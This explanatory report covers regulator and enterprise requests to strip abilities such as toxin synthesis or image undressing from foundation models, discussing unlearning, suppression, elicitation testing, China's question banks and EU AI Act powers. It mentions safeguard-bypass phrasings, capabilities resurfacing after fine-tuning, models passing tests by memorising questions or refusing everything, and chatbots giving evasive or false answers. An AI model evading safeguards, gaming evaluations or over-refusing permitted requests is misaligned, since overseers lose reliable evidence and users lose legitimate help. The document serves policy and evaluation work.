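# Regulator and enterprise requests to remove capabilities from foundation models

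## What it means to ask for a capability to be removed

A capability removal request is a demand that an AI model lack, or stop offering, a particular ability. It comes from a *requester* outside the technical staff of the *provider*, the company that develops the model and makes it available. The requester may be a regulator, a business customer, a rights holder such as a publisher, or a firm that supplied training data. Such requests usually concern *foundation models*, large AI models trained on broad data so that one model can serve many tasks. A *capability* is the ability to perform a particular type of task, whether or not the provider normally allows it. Capabilities that outsiders have wanted removed include undressing people in photographs and finding exploitable flaws in software.

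Suppose a health ministry asks a chatbot's provider to make sure the chatbot will "not help anyone make a toxin". An engineer would not know how to act on this typical request, even though it sounds complete. It could mean deleting a few documents, removing the model's knowledge of a branch of chemistry, blocking certain answers or checking who is asking. How much of this is possible depends on how the provider made the model.

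### How a model comes to have an ability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, describes model development in stages. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other material, and they can already leave things out at this stage. In *pre-training*, they run billions or trillions of these examples through a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections. The adjustable strengths of these connections are the model's *weights*, or parameters. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, after which the weights hold what the model has learned.

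*Fine-tuning* trains the model further, either on a smaller set of chosen material, such as worked examples of a task, or by rewarding answers that people prefer. The provider then builds a *system* around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. When a user asks a question, the system passes it to the model, which computes an answer using its weights. A provider can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, or publish them, which makes the model *open-weight*.

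Developers don't write a separate module for toxins when they build a foundation model. The model's weights are a list of unlabeled numbers, 2.8 trillion of them in Kimi K3, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Individual facts overlap across the weights, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains, so a change aimed at one fact can disturb others. A single ability, such as arithmetic or translation, may also depend on several components in different layers of the network, according to *SCALPEL* (2026).

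A capability can be spread unevenly across a model, though. Language models contain many small units called attention heads, which pick out the parts of the input relevant to the current computation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that switching off as few as five heads lowered scores on a chosen ability by up to 60% and left unrelated abilities largely intact.

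Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, measured the concentration in three small models. They paired hazardous questions about biology, chemistry and hacking with harmless ones on the same topics. They then swapped the internal signals of individual components between the two versions, in both directions, and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct answer moved. The most influential fifth of the components carried between 47% and 58% of the total effect, depending on the model, and the top two-fifths carried 70% to 79%. A provider could therefore target the most influential components, but the rest of the effect is spread across many others. Neither team tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold in models a hundred times larger. The ministry's provider might well find components that matter a great deal for questions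 about toxins, but it would not find the capability stored in one place that it could delete.

### What exactly should go

The ministry could mean at least four different things, and a provider could deliver one without the others.

A request to remove a capability might refer to a piece of data, such as a leaked laboratory protocol that the provider collected from the web. This is the easy case, because the provider can search the dataset for the protocol and delete it before training.

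A request to remove a capability might refer to a body of knowledge, such as everything the model can state about how toxins are made. But a model can produce facts that appear nowhere in its training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *observed* information, which developers showed to the model, from *latent* information, which follows from patterns across what they showed it. If one training text mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Similarly, a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and few ministries would want a chatbot without high-school chemistry.

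A request to remove a capability might refer to an ability, such as planning a preparation or working out why an attempt failed. A model can keep an ability after losing the related knowledge, because users can supply that knowledge themselves. Someone who already has a recipe can paste it into the chat and ask for an explanation of the difficult step, and a model that reads and reasons well about chemistry in general may be able to explain it without having seen the recipe in training.

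A request to remove a capability might also refer to a type of output, such as step-by-step instructions. The ministry can observe outputs, so they are the natural thing to complain about, but they are a poor guide to harm. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who lacks only one detail of one chemical reaction needed to make a toxin. An answer supplying that detail is innocuous by itself, but it lets the user finish making the toxin.

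The verb "help" adds to these problems, because whether an answer helps depends on what the user already knows and can do in a laboratory, and nobody can determine that by examining the model. The ministry has described a real-world outcome that the provider only partly controls.

### Removal, suppression and access restriction

A provider can also deal with a capability in different ways. *Removal* changes the model so that it no longer has the capability. *Suppression* keeps the capability from showing in outputs, though the model still has it. *Access restriction* leaves the capability in place but offers it only to certain users, in certain places or through certain products.

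Removing a capability is easy to confuse with suppressing it, because a casual user may get equally little from a model that cannot explain how to make a toxin and one that can but declines. Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that removing information from a model and keeping it out of the outputs are separate goals that need different methods and may be treated differently in law.

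A trained model doesn't store its training documents as separate records that can be found and erased, as a database does, so the strict way to remove a document is to drop it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard", but it is often prohibitively expensive and guarantees little about what the new model will produce. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs that included the character, from places like Disney World. The model generates something very like Mickey Mouse when prompted for him.

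Suppression acts directly on the outputs, which Bogen and colleagues suspect are what interested parties often care about. But a filter that blocks toxin recipes has to be able to detect them, so the system as a whole keeps some of the information even if the model has lost it. The law has accepted suppression instead of deletion before. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google should act on "right to be forgotten" requests by hiding links from searchers in the member states. The court did not necessarily require Google to erase the underlying data, nor to hide the links worldwide.

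Access restriction often uses the same mechanisms as suppression but applies them only to some users. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a hacking evaluation in which testers ran closed American models with their outer safeguards disabled, while the versions sold to the public have them enabled. The provider had not removed the capabilities that these safeguards block. A similar arrangement would violate the wording of the ministry's request, which says "anyone", but the ministry might still want it after hearing from poison-control centres and antidote developers.

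Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers not to expect a model that does "everything but X". They take the point from the computer scientist Ed Felten, who called the same hope about ordinary computers the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". A toaster cannot design a bioweapon because it can do little besides make toast, whereas the flexibility that makes a general-purpose machine useful also gives it other ways to do a forbidden task. This argument is convincing against perfect removal, but it has less force against a requester who would settle for making the task much harder.

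### Three places to act

The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available methods by whether the provider applies them to the training data, the model, or the system around it. It defines alignment as training a model to follow human intentions and values, which depends heavily on context. Capability control, by its definition, sets limits that hold in every context, even when someone is deliberately trying to get around them. The paper separates the two because attackers can exploit rules that depend on context, typically by presenting a harmful question as an educational one.

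The provider can filter material about toxins out of the training data so that the model never learns from it. The filter has to catch nearly everything that contributes to the capability, but tracing a capability back to particular documents is an unsolved research problem. Much of the relevant material is also useful in medicine. If the capability turns up anyway, the provider has to filter again and pay for another training run. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI left cyber-related data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. This reduced the model's hacking ability but came nowhere near eliminating it. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, and it still beat its predecessor.

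The provider can change the model itself by adjusting its weights, usually after the main training. It can train the model to refuse questions about toxins, reward it for harmless answers, edit the components that seem responsible, or apply one of the techniques known as unlearning. Unlike filtering, these methods can start from an incomplete set of examples. But many of them only suppress the capability. Siddiqui and colleagues cite several results in which further training, sometimes on unrelated material, brought back a supposedly lost capability. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) found no after-training method, among those tested, that removed a capability both selectively and durably.

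In the system around the model, the provider can add standing instructions, use a *classifier* (a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks forbidden ones), or cut off the model's access to certain tools. Rules about tools can give firm guarantees in some cases, whatever the model attempts. Classifiers are probabilistic, so some questions about toxins will get past them. None of these controls changes the weights, so they can suppress a capability or restrict access to it but cannot remove it.

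System-level controls such as filters also depend on the provider running the system. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters, and AsiaOne notes that the original developer then has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. For such models, Siddiqui and colleagues consider controlling the training data the most robust defence. System-level controls suit a different danger, which is that a model may assemble harmful instructions from harmless knowledge that no data filter would have removed. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend using all three layers at once.

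They also take up the objection that knowledge in large models is too diffuse for anyone to remove part of it without damaging the rest. They accept that removal may never stop an adversary with unlimited resources and full access to the weights, but reply that most realistic adversaries have limited resources, and that making things harder for them is worth doing. If that is right, the useful question for the ministry is how much effort the chatbot should withstand, and from what sort of person, which the word "anyone" doesn't specify.

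### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Requesters who look for a technical term will soon find "unlearning". The word entered machine learning in 2015, and much of the early work responded to European data-protection law, under which a person can ask a company to erase personal data, possibly after the company has trained a model on it. Researchers later extended the term to dangerous knowledge, artistic styles, toxic language and much else. In 2026, two groups of researchers complained that their field uses it for too many things.

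Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in the position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to go back to the narrow meaning. Let *D* be the training data and *F*, the *forget set*, a precisely specified part of it. Retraining on *D* without *F* would produce a certain range of models, a range because training involves chance. A procedure is unlearning, on their definition, if the models it produces fall within a stated distance *τ* of that range:

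Dist(unlearned models, models retrained on *D* without *F*) ≤ *τ*

Researchers may choose how to measure the distance, but they always compare against the retrained model. The definition does not require the unlearned model to fail at anything. If a model retrained without *F* could still explain how to make the toxin from the rest of *D*, a correctly unlearned model should explain it too.

The ministry's request does not fit this definition, because the ministry has a policy but no *F*, and somebody has to decide what the policy covers. Yoon and colleagues use the example of bomb-making, where someone must decide whether the system should block only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry as well. Inspecting the training data cannot settle that. They would use other names for the usual responses to such a request, including suppression, editing and refusal, and judge each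 by what it is meant to achieve. A chatbot that declines every question about toxins may be exactly what the ministry needs, but its refusals are not evidence that the influence of any training data has been removed.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but reverses the names. It uses *untraining* for cancelling the effect of listed examples, and *unlearning* for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the listed examples are only a sample. In its example, a model has learned to recognise shapes from many circles and a few stars. After untraining on two circles and one star, the model will still recognise those circles, because many others remain in the data, but it may miss the star. Unlearning would aim for the model that would have resulted from training with no circles or stars.

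Under this usage, the ministry is asking for unlearning after all. But the definition is harder to apply because it compares the result with a model trained without *any* example of the behaviour, and Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody may be able to list every example. A few samples do not define the behaviour either, since twenty toxin recipes are consistent with a ban on those twenty toxins, on all toxins, or on laboratory instructions in general.

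Yoon and colleagues would accept the separate terms "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as a compromise, provided that each had its own standard of proof. Until researchers agree on a similar distinction, requesters would do better to avoid the word "unlearning". A provider told to "unlearn toxins" could delete a list of documents without removing the ability, or train the model to refuse without removing anything, and could cite published work that uses the term either way.

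### The steps of a request

Whichever of these the ministry chooses, its request must go through six steps: specification, acceptance, implementation, checking, enforcement and, if the provider has withdrawn a model or capability in the meantime, reinstatement. No request is known to have gone through all six under a single procedure.

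## Turning a plain-language request into something that can be tested

A request becomes a *specification* when it states, in testable terms, what the model must not do and what it must still do. The health ministry can write one without knowing how a neural network works, but it has to make several policy decisions that the provider's engineers can't properly make for it. One is how much help for antidote researchers the ministry would give up to hinder poisoners.

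### What the requester has to decide

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Conceptual Framework for Requirements Engineering of Pretrained-Model-Enabled Systems* that customers rarely know what a large model can and cannot do, and may overestimate it. They propose starting from a catalogue of the model's known abilities and letting the customer revise the request against it. In their example, a customer who wants "high-quality blog posts" ends up asking for posts on technology topics, 500 to 1,000 words long, without plagiarism. The revised request is easier to test because anyone can count words, but two readers could still disagree about whether a post is plagiarized.

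The ministry's sentence about toxins leaves at least seven things open. The answers below are invented, and another ministry could reasonably choose differently.

| Decision | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Forbidden tasks | Giving a preparation route for any toxin on an attached list; working out why a preparation failed |
| Neighbouring tasks that must survive | Explaining symptoms and antidotes; food-safety advice; high-school chemistry |
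| Users and products covered | Everyone who uses the public chatbot or pays for direct access to the model, except verified poison-control centres |
| Effort allowed in an elicitation test | Two chemists with 40 hours each, using the product as customers do |
| Pass marks | At most 1 useful answer per 1,000 forbidden questions and 30 refusals per 1,000 permitted ones; no complete preparation route found by the chemists |
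| Deadline | 60 days after the provider accepts |
| Expiry date | Two years, with a new test whenever the provider replaces the model |

An *elicitation test* is an attempt to bring back a capability that the provider has supposedly removed. Unlimited effort may defeat any removal, so a provider can never show that it has met a request that sets no limit on the tester's effort. If the limit is very low, such as asking each question once in plain English, a model that has only learned to decline will pass.

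*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a stated level of effort. It tests whether chatbots with long-term memory have forgotten a fact that the user asked them to forget. The researchers put each question about the fact into the same five disguises: an indirect question, a role-play, an opening phrase designed to defeat safeguards, a yes-or-no guess, and a question that needs several steps of reasoning. The wording of the disguises is fixed, so anyone can repeat the test on another system and compare the scores, but the result covers only those five disguises.

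An expiry date matters because some reasons for a restriction are temporary. In June 2025, Chinese developers deliberately restricted their chatbots around the Gaokao, the national college entrance examination, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Such a restriction has little purpose after the exam. The toxins on the ministry's list will stay dangerous, but the list will go out of date and the provider will replace the tested model.

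### Where the wording fails

Researchers who study requests to delete information have met the ministry's problem on a smaller scale, where they can measure it. The 2026 paper *From Domains to Instances* separates requests that name countable items, such as particular clinical records, from those that name a broad domain, such as biosecurity. Earlier researchers had mostly left the boundaries of such domains implicit. Requests that name countable items also cause trouble, although they look much safer.

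Suppose a user tells a chatbot to forget that she lives in Paris. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, notes that the chat history may also contain the remark "I usually run next to river Seine", and the request doesn't make clear whether to delete that too. One experiment in the paper deleted every stored message that was close enough in meaning to the request. At one setting, the chatbot could still answer 9% of questions about the facts users wanted gone, and its accuracy on the facts they wanted kept fell from 100% to 86%. A looser setting removed more of the unwanted facts but cut accuracy on the others to about 26%. The best setting also differed between collections of conversations.

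Ohrimenko's suggested remedy is to show the user every message the system is about to delete and ask for confirmation, as file systems do. This works for chat memory because the system stores the messages separately and can list them. A provider can't give the ministry a list of all the information about toxins in its model. The nearest equivalent would be a set of sample questions, sorted into "must refuse" and "must answer", for the ministry to correct before any engineering starts.

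Even when a publisher's request sounds precise, such as that a model "stop reproducing this song", an engineer has to turn it into data for an unlearning algorithm. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) investigated how to do this and traced the text of "Never Gonna Give You Up" to at least 147 documents in one collection of training data. Copies and fragments of the song also appear online in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review.

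The team then tried to remove 50 works from each of six models, using three ways of searching the training data for relevant text. One unlearning algorithm removed on average about a fifth of the requested passages that the models had been able to reproduce, along with about a quarter of the passages from works that nobody had complained about. When the researchers skipped the search and gave the algorithm the exact passages that they would later test, it removed 99% of the requested passages and 86% of the others. Better wording of the request would not have prevented this damage, but a specification has to cover more than the 50 works for testing to reveal it.

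Jha and colleagues could measure all this because they had defined the request in numbers. They counted a passage as reproducible if the model, given 100 characters of the work, assigned at least a 0.1% probability to the exact next 100 characters. They also specified what the model should still know. A model that can no longer recite *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* should still know that the Dursleys make Harry sleep in the cupboard under the stairs.

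The ministry's wording does not make that distinction between reciting a book and knowing about it. It names a topic, "toxins", but the harm lies in particular tasks. A ban on the topic would block a parent asking which garden berries are poisonous, and it could let through someone who describes a failed reaction without naming the product. *Confess What You Know* (2026) found problems with errors in both directions: an incomplete request leaves memorised material in the model, while a request padded with material the model never learned removes nothing extra and severely damages the model's general usefulness.

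Even a well-chosen task can be posed in many forms. *OFMU* (2025) treats paraphrases, questions that need two or three steps, and questions in another language as parts of the same request, and reports that some unlearning methods do worse on the last two. The ministry's request therefore has to name Portuguese if the removal should cover questions in that language.

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) spells out a small request almost in full. The fact to delete is that Avery Collins, an invented person, works at Northbridge University. The model must not reveal the employer in answer to a direct question, a paraphrase, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a question about a related fact, a request for a list or summary, or a reversed question that starts from the university. It must also stay just as useful on unrelated examples. A request to remove a list of toxins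 would need this much detail for each entry.

### China's question banks and pass marks

China has gone further in practice, and for a much wider set of prohibitions. In February 2024 a national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It sets out how companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar services to the Chinese public should test them. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which has been in force since 1 November 2025. The two texts share a list of 31 risks and almost all the numbers below.

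| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Providers build the question banks themselves and should update them at least once a month. The bank of questions the model should refuse must cover 17 of the 31 risks, with at least 20 questions on each.

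TC260 put both refusal marks in the main text as requirements. In the national standard, the 90% mark is in the main text, but the refusal marks and the sizes of the banks are in an appendix headed "for Reference". The main text still requires a service to refuse obviously extreme questions and attempts to obtain illegal content, and to answer everything else, but it sets no percentages for this. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, considers it unclear whether anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 version, given the fierce competition in the Chinese industry.

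The test needs the mark for permitted questions because, with only the 95% mark, a provider could pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. Xie and colleagues make the same point about memory. If a test checks only whether a fact has disappeared, a system can get full marks by wiping its entire memory, never storing the fact, or declining all related questions. When they scored both sides, no system they tested fully met more than 1.5% of the requests. In the Chinese question banks, the permitted questions are deliberately close to the forbidden ones. They must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a general-purpose chatbot can't pass by avoiding politics.

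But a refusal rate doesn't measure whether the answers are any good. A chatbot can meet the 5% mark by giving evasive or false answers. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports on research in *PNAS Nexus* which found that Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately. Training data and corporate caution could produce the same pattern, so the standards may not be the cause. Still, a ministry that wants to preserve antidote advice should have pharmacists grade that advice, in addition to counting refusals.

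Many of the categories are political. The first group of eight covers violations of "socialist core values". It begins with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and also includes harming the national image, undermining national unity, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Elsewhere in its document, TC260 urges providers to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but the list of 31 risks mentions neither. The method doesn't depend on the content, so a government that can specify and test for the absence of toxin recipes can do the same for criticism of itself. That is a reason to ask who may write the list, in addition to judging its quality.

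The 2024 document lets the provider run the tests itself or hire an outside agency. The company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal side must sign an in-house report, though one person may sign in two of these roles. Providers submit the report when they file their service with the authorities. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, identify these authorities as the provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

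The regulator also does its own checking. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who guided companies through the process in the spring of 2024. They said provincial regulators used test accounts to examine a model before launch, and companies retrained it, sometimes several times, until the regulator was satisfied. Some said the regulator had contracted out the testing. The regulator does not publish what it tests, but everyone interviewed expected politically and legally sensitive content to come first. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again.

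By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 72 for March and April 2026. These figures show that a government can put hundreds of products through this kind of process, but not how well the products do on forbidden questions, because the authorities publish only the successful filings, without scores.

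Another weakness is that providers may know the questions in advance. The national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible engineering, but if a company trains its model on the questions that later decide whether it passes, a good score may mean only that the model has learned those questions. The ministry should keep some of its questions secret.

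### Testing a stand-in for the dangerous ability

A complete answer key for a test on toxins would be a manual for making them, a problem that a test for slander doesn't have. Researchers therefore use a *proxy*, something safer to measure that they expect to rise and fall with the dangerous ability. A widely used one is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Jha and colleagues cite as a benchmark for unlearning hazardous knowledge. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Because its makers intended to publish the questions, they chose ones close to dangerous knowledge and left out the most sensitive details.

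Each question has four options, so a model without knowledge of the subject should score about 25%. If a model's score falls from a high level to about 25% and it still scores well on ordinary biology and chemistry, it has probably lost access to some relevant knowledge. The test has considerable advantages for a requester with no laboratory, because it is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and a computer can mark it.

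WMDP tests the recognition of facts, but a model that has lost the facts may still be able to work with a recipe that the user supplies. A model that has learned to do badly on multiple-choice questions may also give the same information in an essay. A high score can overstate the danger, since a model can know textbook facts and still be of little practical use to a poisoner.

A low WMDP score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, but weak evidence that it can't help. The ministry could use the benchmark for a first screening, then add tests closer to the tasks it forbids. In these tests, chemists would supply documents, ask for a plan or a diagnosis, and judge whether the answer would have helped. Such tests cost much more, and the testers would have to keep the results confidential.

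### What a perfect score proves

Suppose testers put 500 forbidden questions to the chatbot and it doesn't give a useful answer to any of them. This doesn't prove that the capability is gone, though the ministry might conclude that it does. The following calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, gives the strongest conclusion the test can support. It assumes that the testers picked the questions independently and at random from the kind of requests the chatbot will receive in use.

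If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through 500 questions without a failure is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.006

A model that makes no errors on 500 test questions could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, or 6,000 failures per million similar requests. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of questions, so ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 questions without a failure. The Chinese refusal mark is far looser, since a model can answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. At that rate, it would answer 50,000 in a million.

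Whether 0.6% is acceptable depends on the harm. It may be excellent for rude jokes but far too high for toxin recipes. The calculation is also optimistic, because people who want a recipe don't pick their questions at random. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 45% chance of at least one useful answer. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, change the wording and share what works. Once someone has posted a reliable phrasing online, the model will fail close to 100% of the time for everyone who copies it, even if its average failure rate on ordinary questions is low.

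Asking more random questions doesn't solve this problem, because a random sample may never contain the phrasing that works. The ministry also needs a pass mark based on people trying to make the chatbot fail. In the invented specification above, this is the requirement that two chemists find no complete preparation route in 40 hours each. If they found none, the ministry would not have a rate per million, but it would have evidence about the people it is worried about.

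## What statutes and bills let authorities demand

The health ministry can hold a provider to its specification, including the list of toxins and the pass marks, only if it has a legal power to demand compliance or persuades an authority that has one. The European Union has had enforceable powers over AI models since August 2026, and since December it has banned AI products that make certain sexual images. The United States has several bills but no federal statute designed to let authorities make such demands.

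### How the European Commission can act against a model

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The Act has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", roughly the same as foundation models, and for the systems that companies build on them. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), restates that only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules for models. The Commission does this through its AI Office. A national health ministry therefore can't use the Act to order a provider to change a model, and has to put its case to the Commission.

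Under the EU AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can file a complaint, and the Commission must hear the company's views before closing any case it opens as a result. Such a complaint is the closest thing in the Act to a removal request from a business customer, but the customer has to allege that the provider broke the law, so it can't file one just because it wants a different model.

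Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for documents and information, stating the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. If the answers don't settle whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. If the Act already classes a model as carrying systemic risk, the Office can also evaluate it to investigate such risks, meaning risks of serious effects across the EU on such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, note that the first draft of the Act's code of practice listed chemical and biological risks as systemic, so a model's ability to help with toxins should count.

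*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state during use, up to the level of access that the provider's own employees have. This matters for capability requests because a tester who can only chat with a model will struggle to tell whether a capability has been removed or only suppressed. With the weights, evaluators could train the model further and see whether the capability returns. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the tests, which would help keep the questions secret. It may appoint outside experts, after checking their ties to the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

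*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider meet its basic duties under the Act, put "mitigation measures" in place, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request mitigation only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". Oddly, the article requires no such finding for withdrawal or recall, which are much harsher. The only stated condition for those is that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

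For the Commission to demand it, removing the model's knowledge of toxins would have to count as a mitigation measure. The article doesn't define the term, so retraining without the relevant chemistry, a classifier on the public chatbot and a check on who is asking could all qualify. It also doesn't require the Commission to specify a passing test result or the related uses the model must still support. A Commission official who wanted removal rather than suppression would have to say so in the request, and might then have to justify why removal was necessary when a filter would have been cheaper.

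Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which can offer its own commitments. If they address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This dialogue is the most promising place in the Act for the kind of specification the ministry needs, since the two sides could agree on test questions and permitted uses before any engineering starts. But the provider could also negotiate a filter in place of removal, possibly without the ministry present, because the article gives third parties no role in the dialogue.

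Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. The same limits apply to refusing access to the model or supplying misleading information.

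The Commission first has to send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can also see the documents behind the findings. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 93 contains no appeal against the requested measure, so a provider that objected to a recall would have to challenge it under the general rules for acts of the Commission, or refuse and contest the fine. A recital of the Act, which law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its *Article 94* page, adds that providers should have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance.

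The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission has added a power the legislators never gave it.

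None of these provisions covers reinstatement in any detail. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a measure proves ineffective or a provider breaks its commitments. But Article 93 doesn't specify what a provider must show before a withdrawn model may return, or how soon the Commission must review the evidence.

### What the Commission has done with these powers

The powers have applied since 2 August 2026. On 11 September, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's autonomous agents, a journalist asked the Commission whether the Act could help in such cases. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could evaluate models and require mitigation, and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

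Earlier formal steps had been much more modest. In late August the AI Office sent its first information requests, to more than 30 providers. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency. They went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the office, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. OpenAI had filed an incident report. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, though Cornelißen does not describe this as an evaluation under Article 92.

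By mid-September the Commission had used the first of its powers and discussed the last. Both steps have some value, since a regulator has to know what a model can do before it can sensibly ask a provider to change it, and the threat of a recall may get a provider to offer commitments. But the important questions remain open, such as how precise a request for mitigation would be and whether the Commission would ever insist on a change to the weights.

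### A ban on products that make sexual images

The EU's other approach names the forbidden output in the law itself. Article 5 of the Act lists prohibited practices, and the 2026 amendment added two after regulators had demanded that the chatbot Grok stop undressing people in images. One covers systems that make or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing the intimate parts or sexual activity of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The two bans have applied since 2 December, according to law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

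A provider breaks the ban if it sells or launches a system intended for making such material, like the "nudifier" apps that undress people in photographs. It also breaks the ban if it sells or launches a system built for something else, but such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. A general-purpose image generator without such safeguards is covered if users can regularly get it to undress people. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

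The legislators explained the ban at length in a *recital*, an introductory passage that guides the interpretation of a law. The recital and the new points together resolve most of the questions about toxins that the ministry had to decide.

| Decision | The answer in the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|
| Forbidden tasks | Making realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without consent, or making an existing image more explicit; making child sexual abuse material |
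| Neighbouring tasks left alone | Nudes of nobody identifiable; non-realistic art; images made with consent; medical uses; changing the background or contrast of an existing intimate image |
| Users and products covered | Systems placed on the EU market or put into service there; users who act for the forbidden purpose |
| Effort the safeguards must withstand | Known and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including ways round the safeguards "without significant technical modification" |
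| Pass mark | Safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely |
| Deadline | 2 December 2026 |
| Expiry date | None, but Article 5 is subject to review |

The European list of forbidden tasks is unusually careful, and a tester could turn much of it into prompts. Its pass mark is less precise than China's, which is a 95% refusal rate on forbidden questions. Two honest engineers could disagree about whether one successful undressing in 10,000 attempts is "sufficiently" rare under the European standard. But that standard can tighten as the technology improves, unlike a fixed percentage.

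The ban in the second row of the table does not cover medical or artistic nudity, but it also does not require providers to keep offering either. An image generator that refuses every request involving bare skin would comply. Unlike the Chinese rules, the recital does not limit refusals of permitted requests, so legislators have left it to the market to limit over-blocking.

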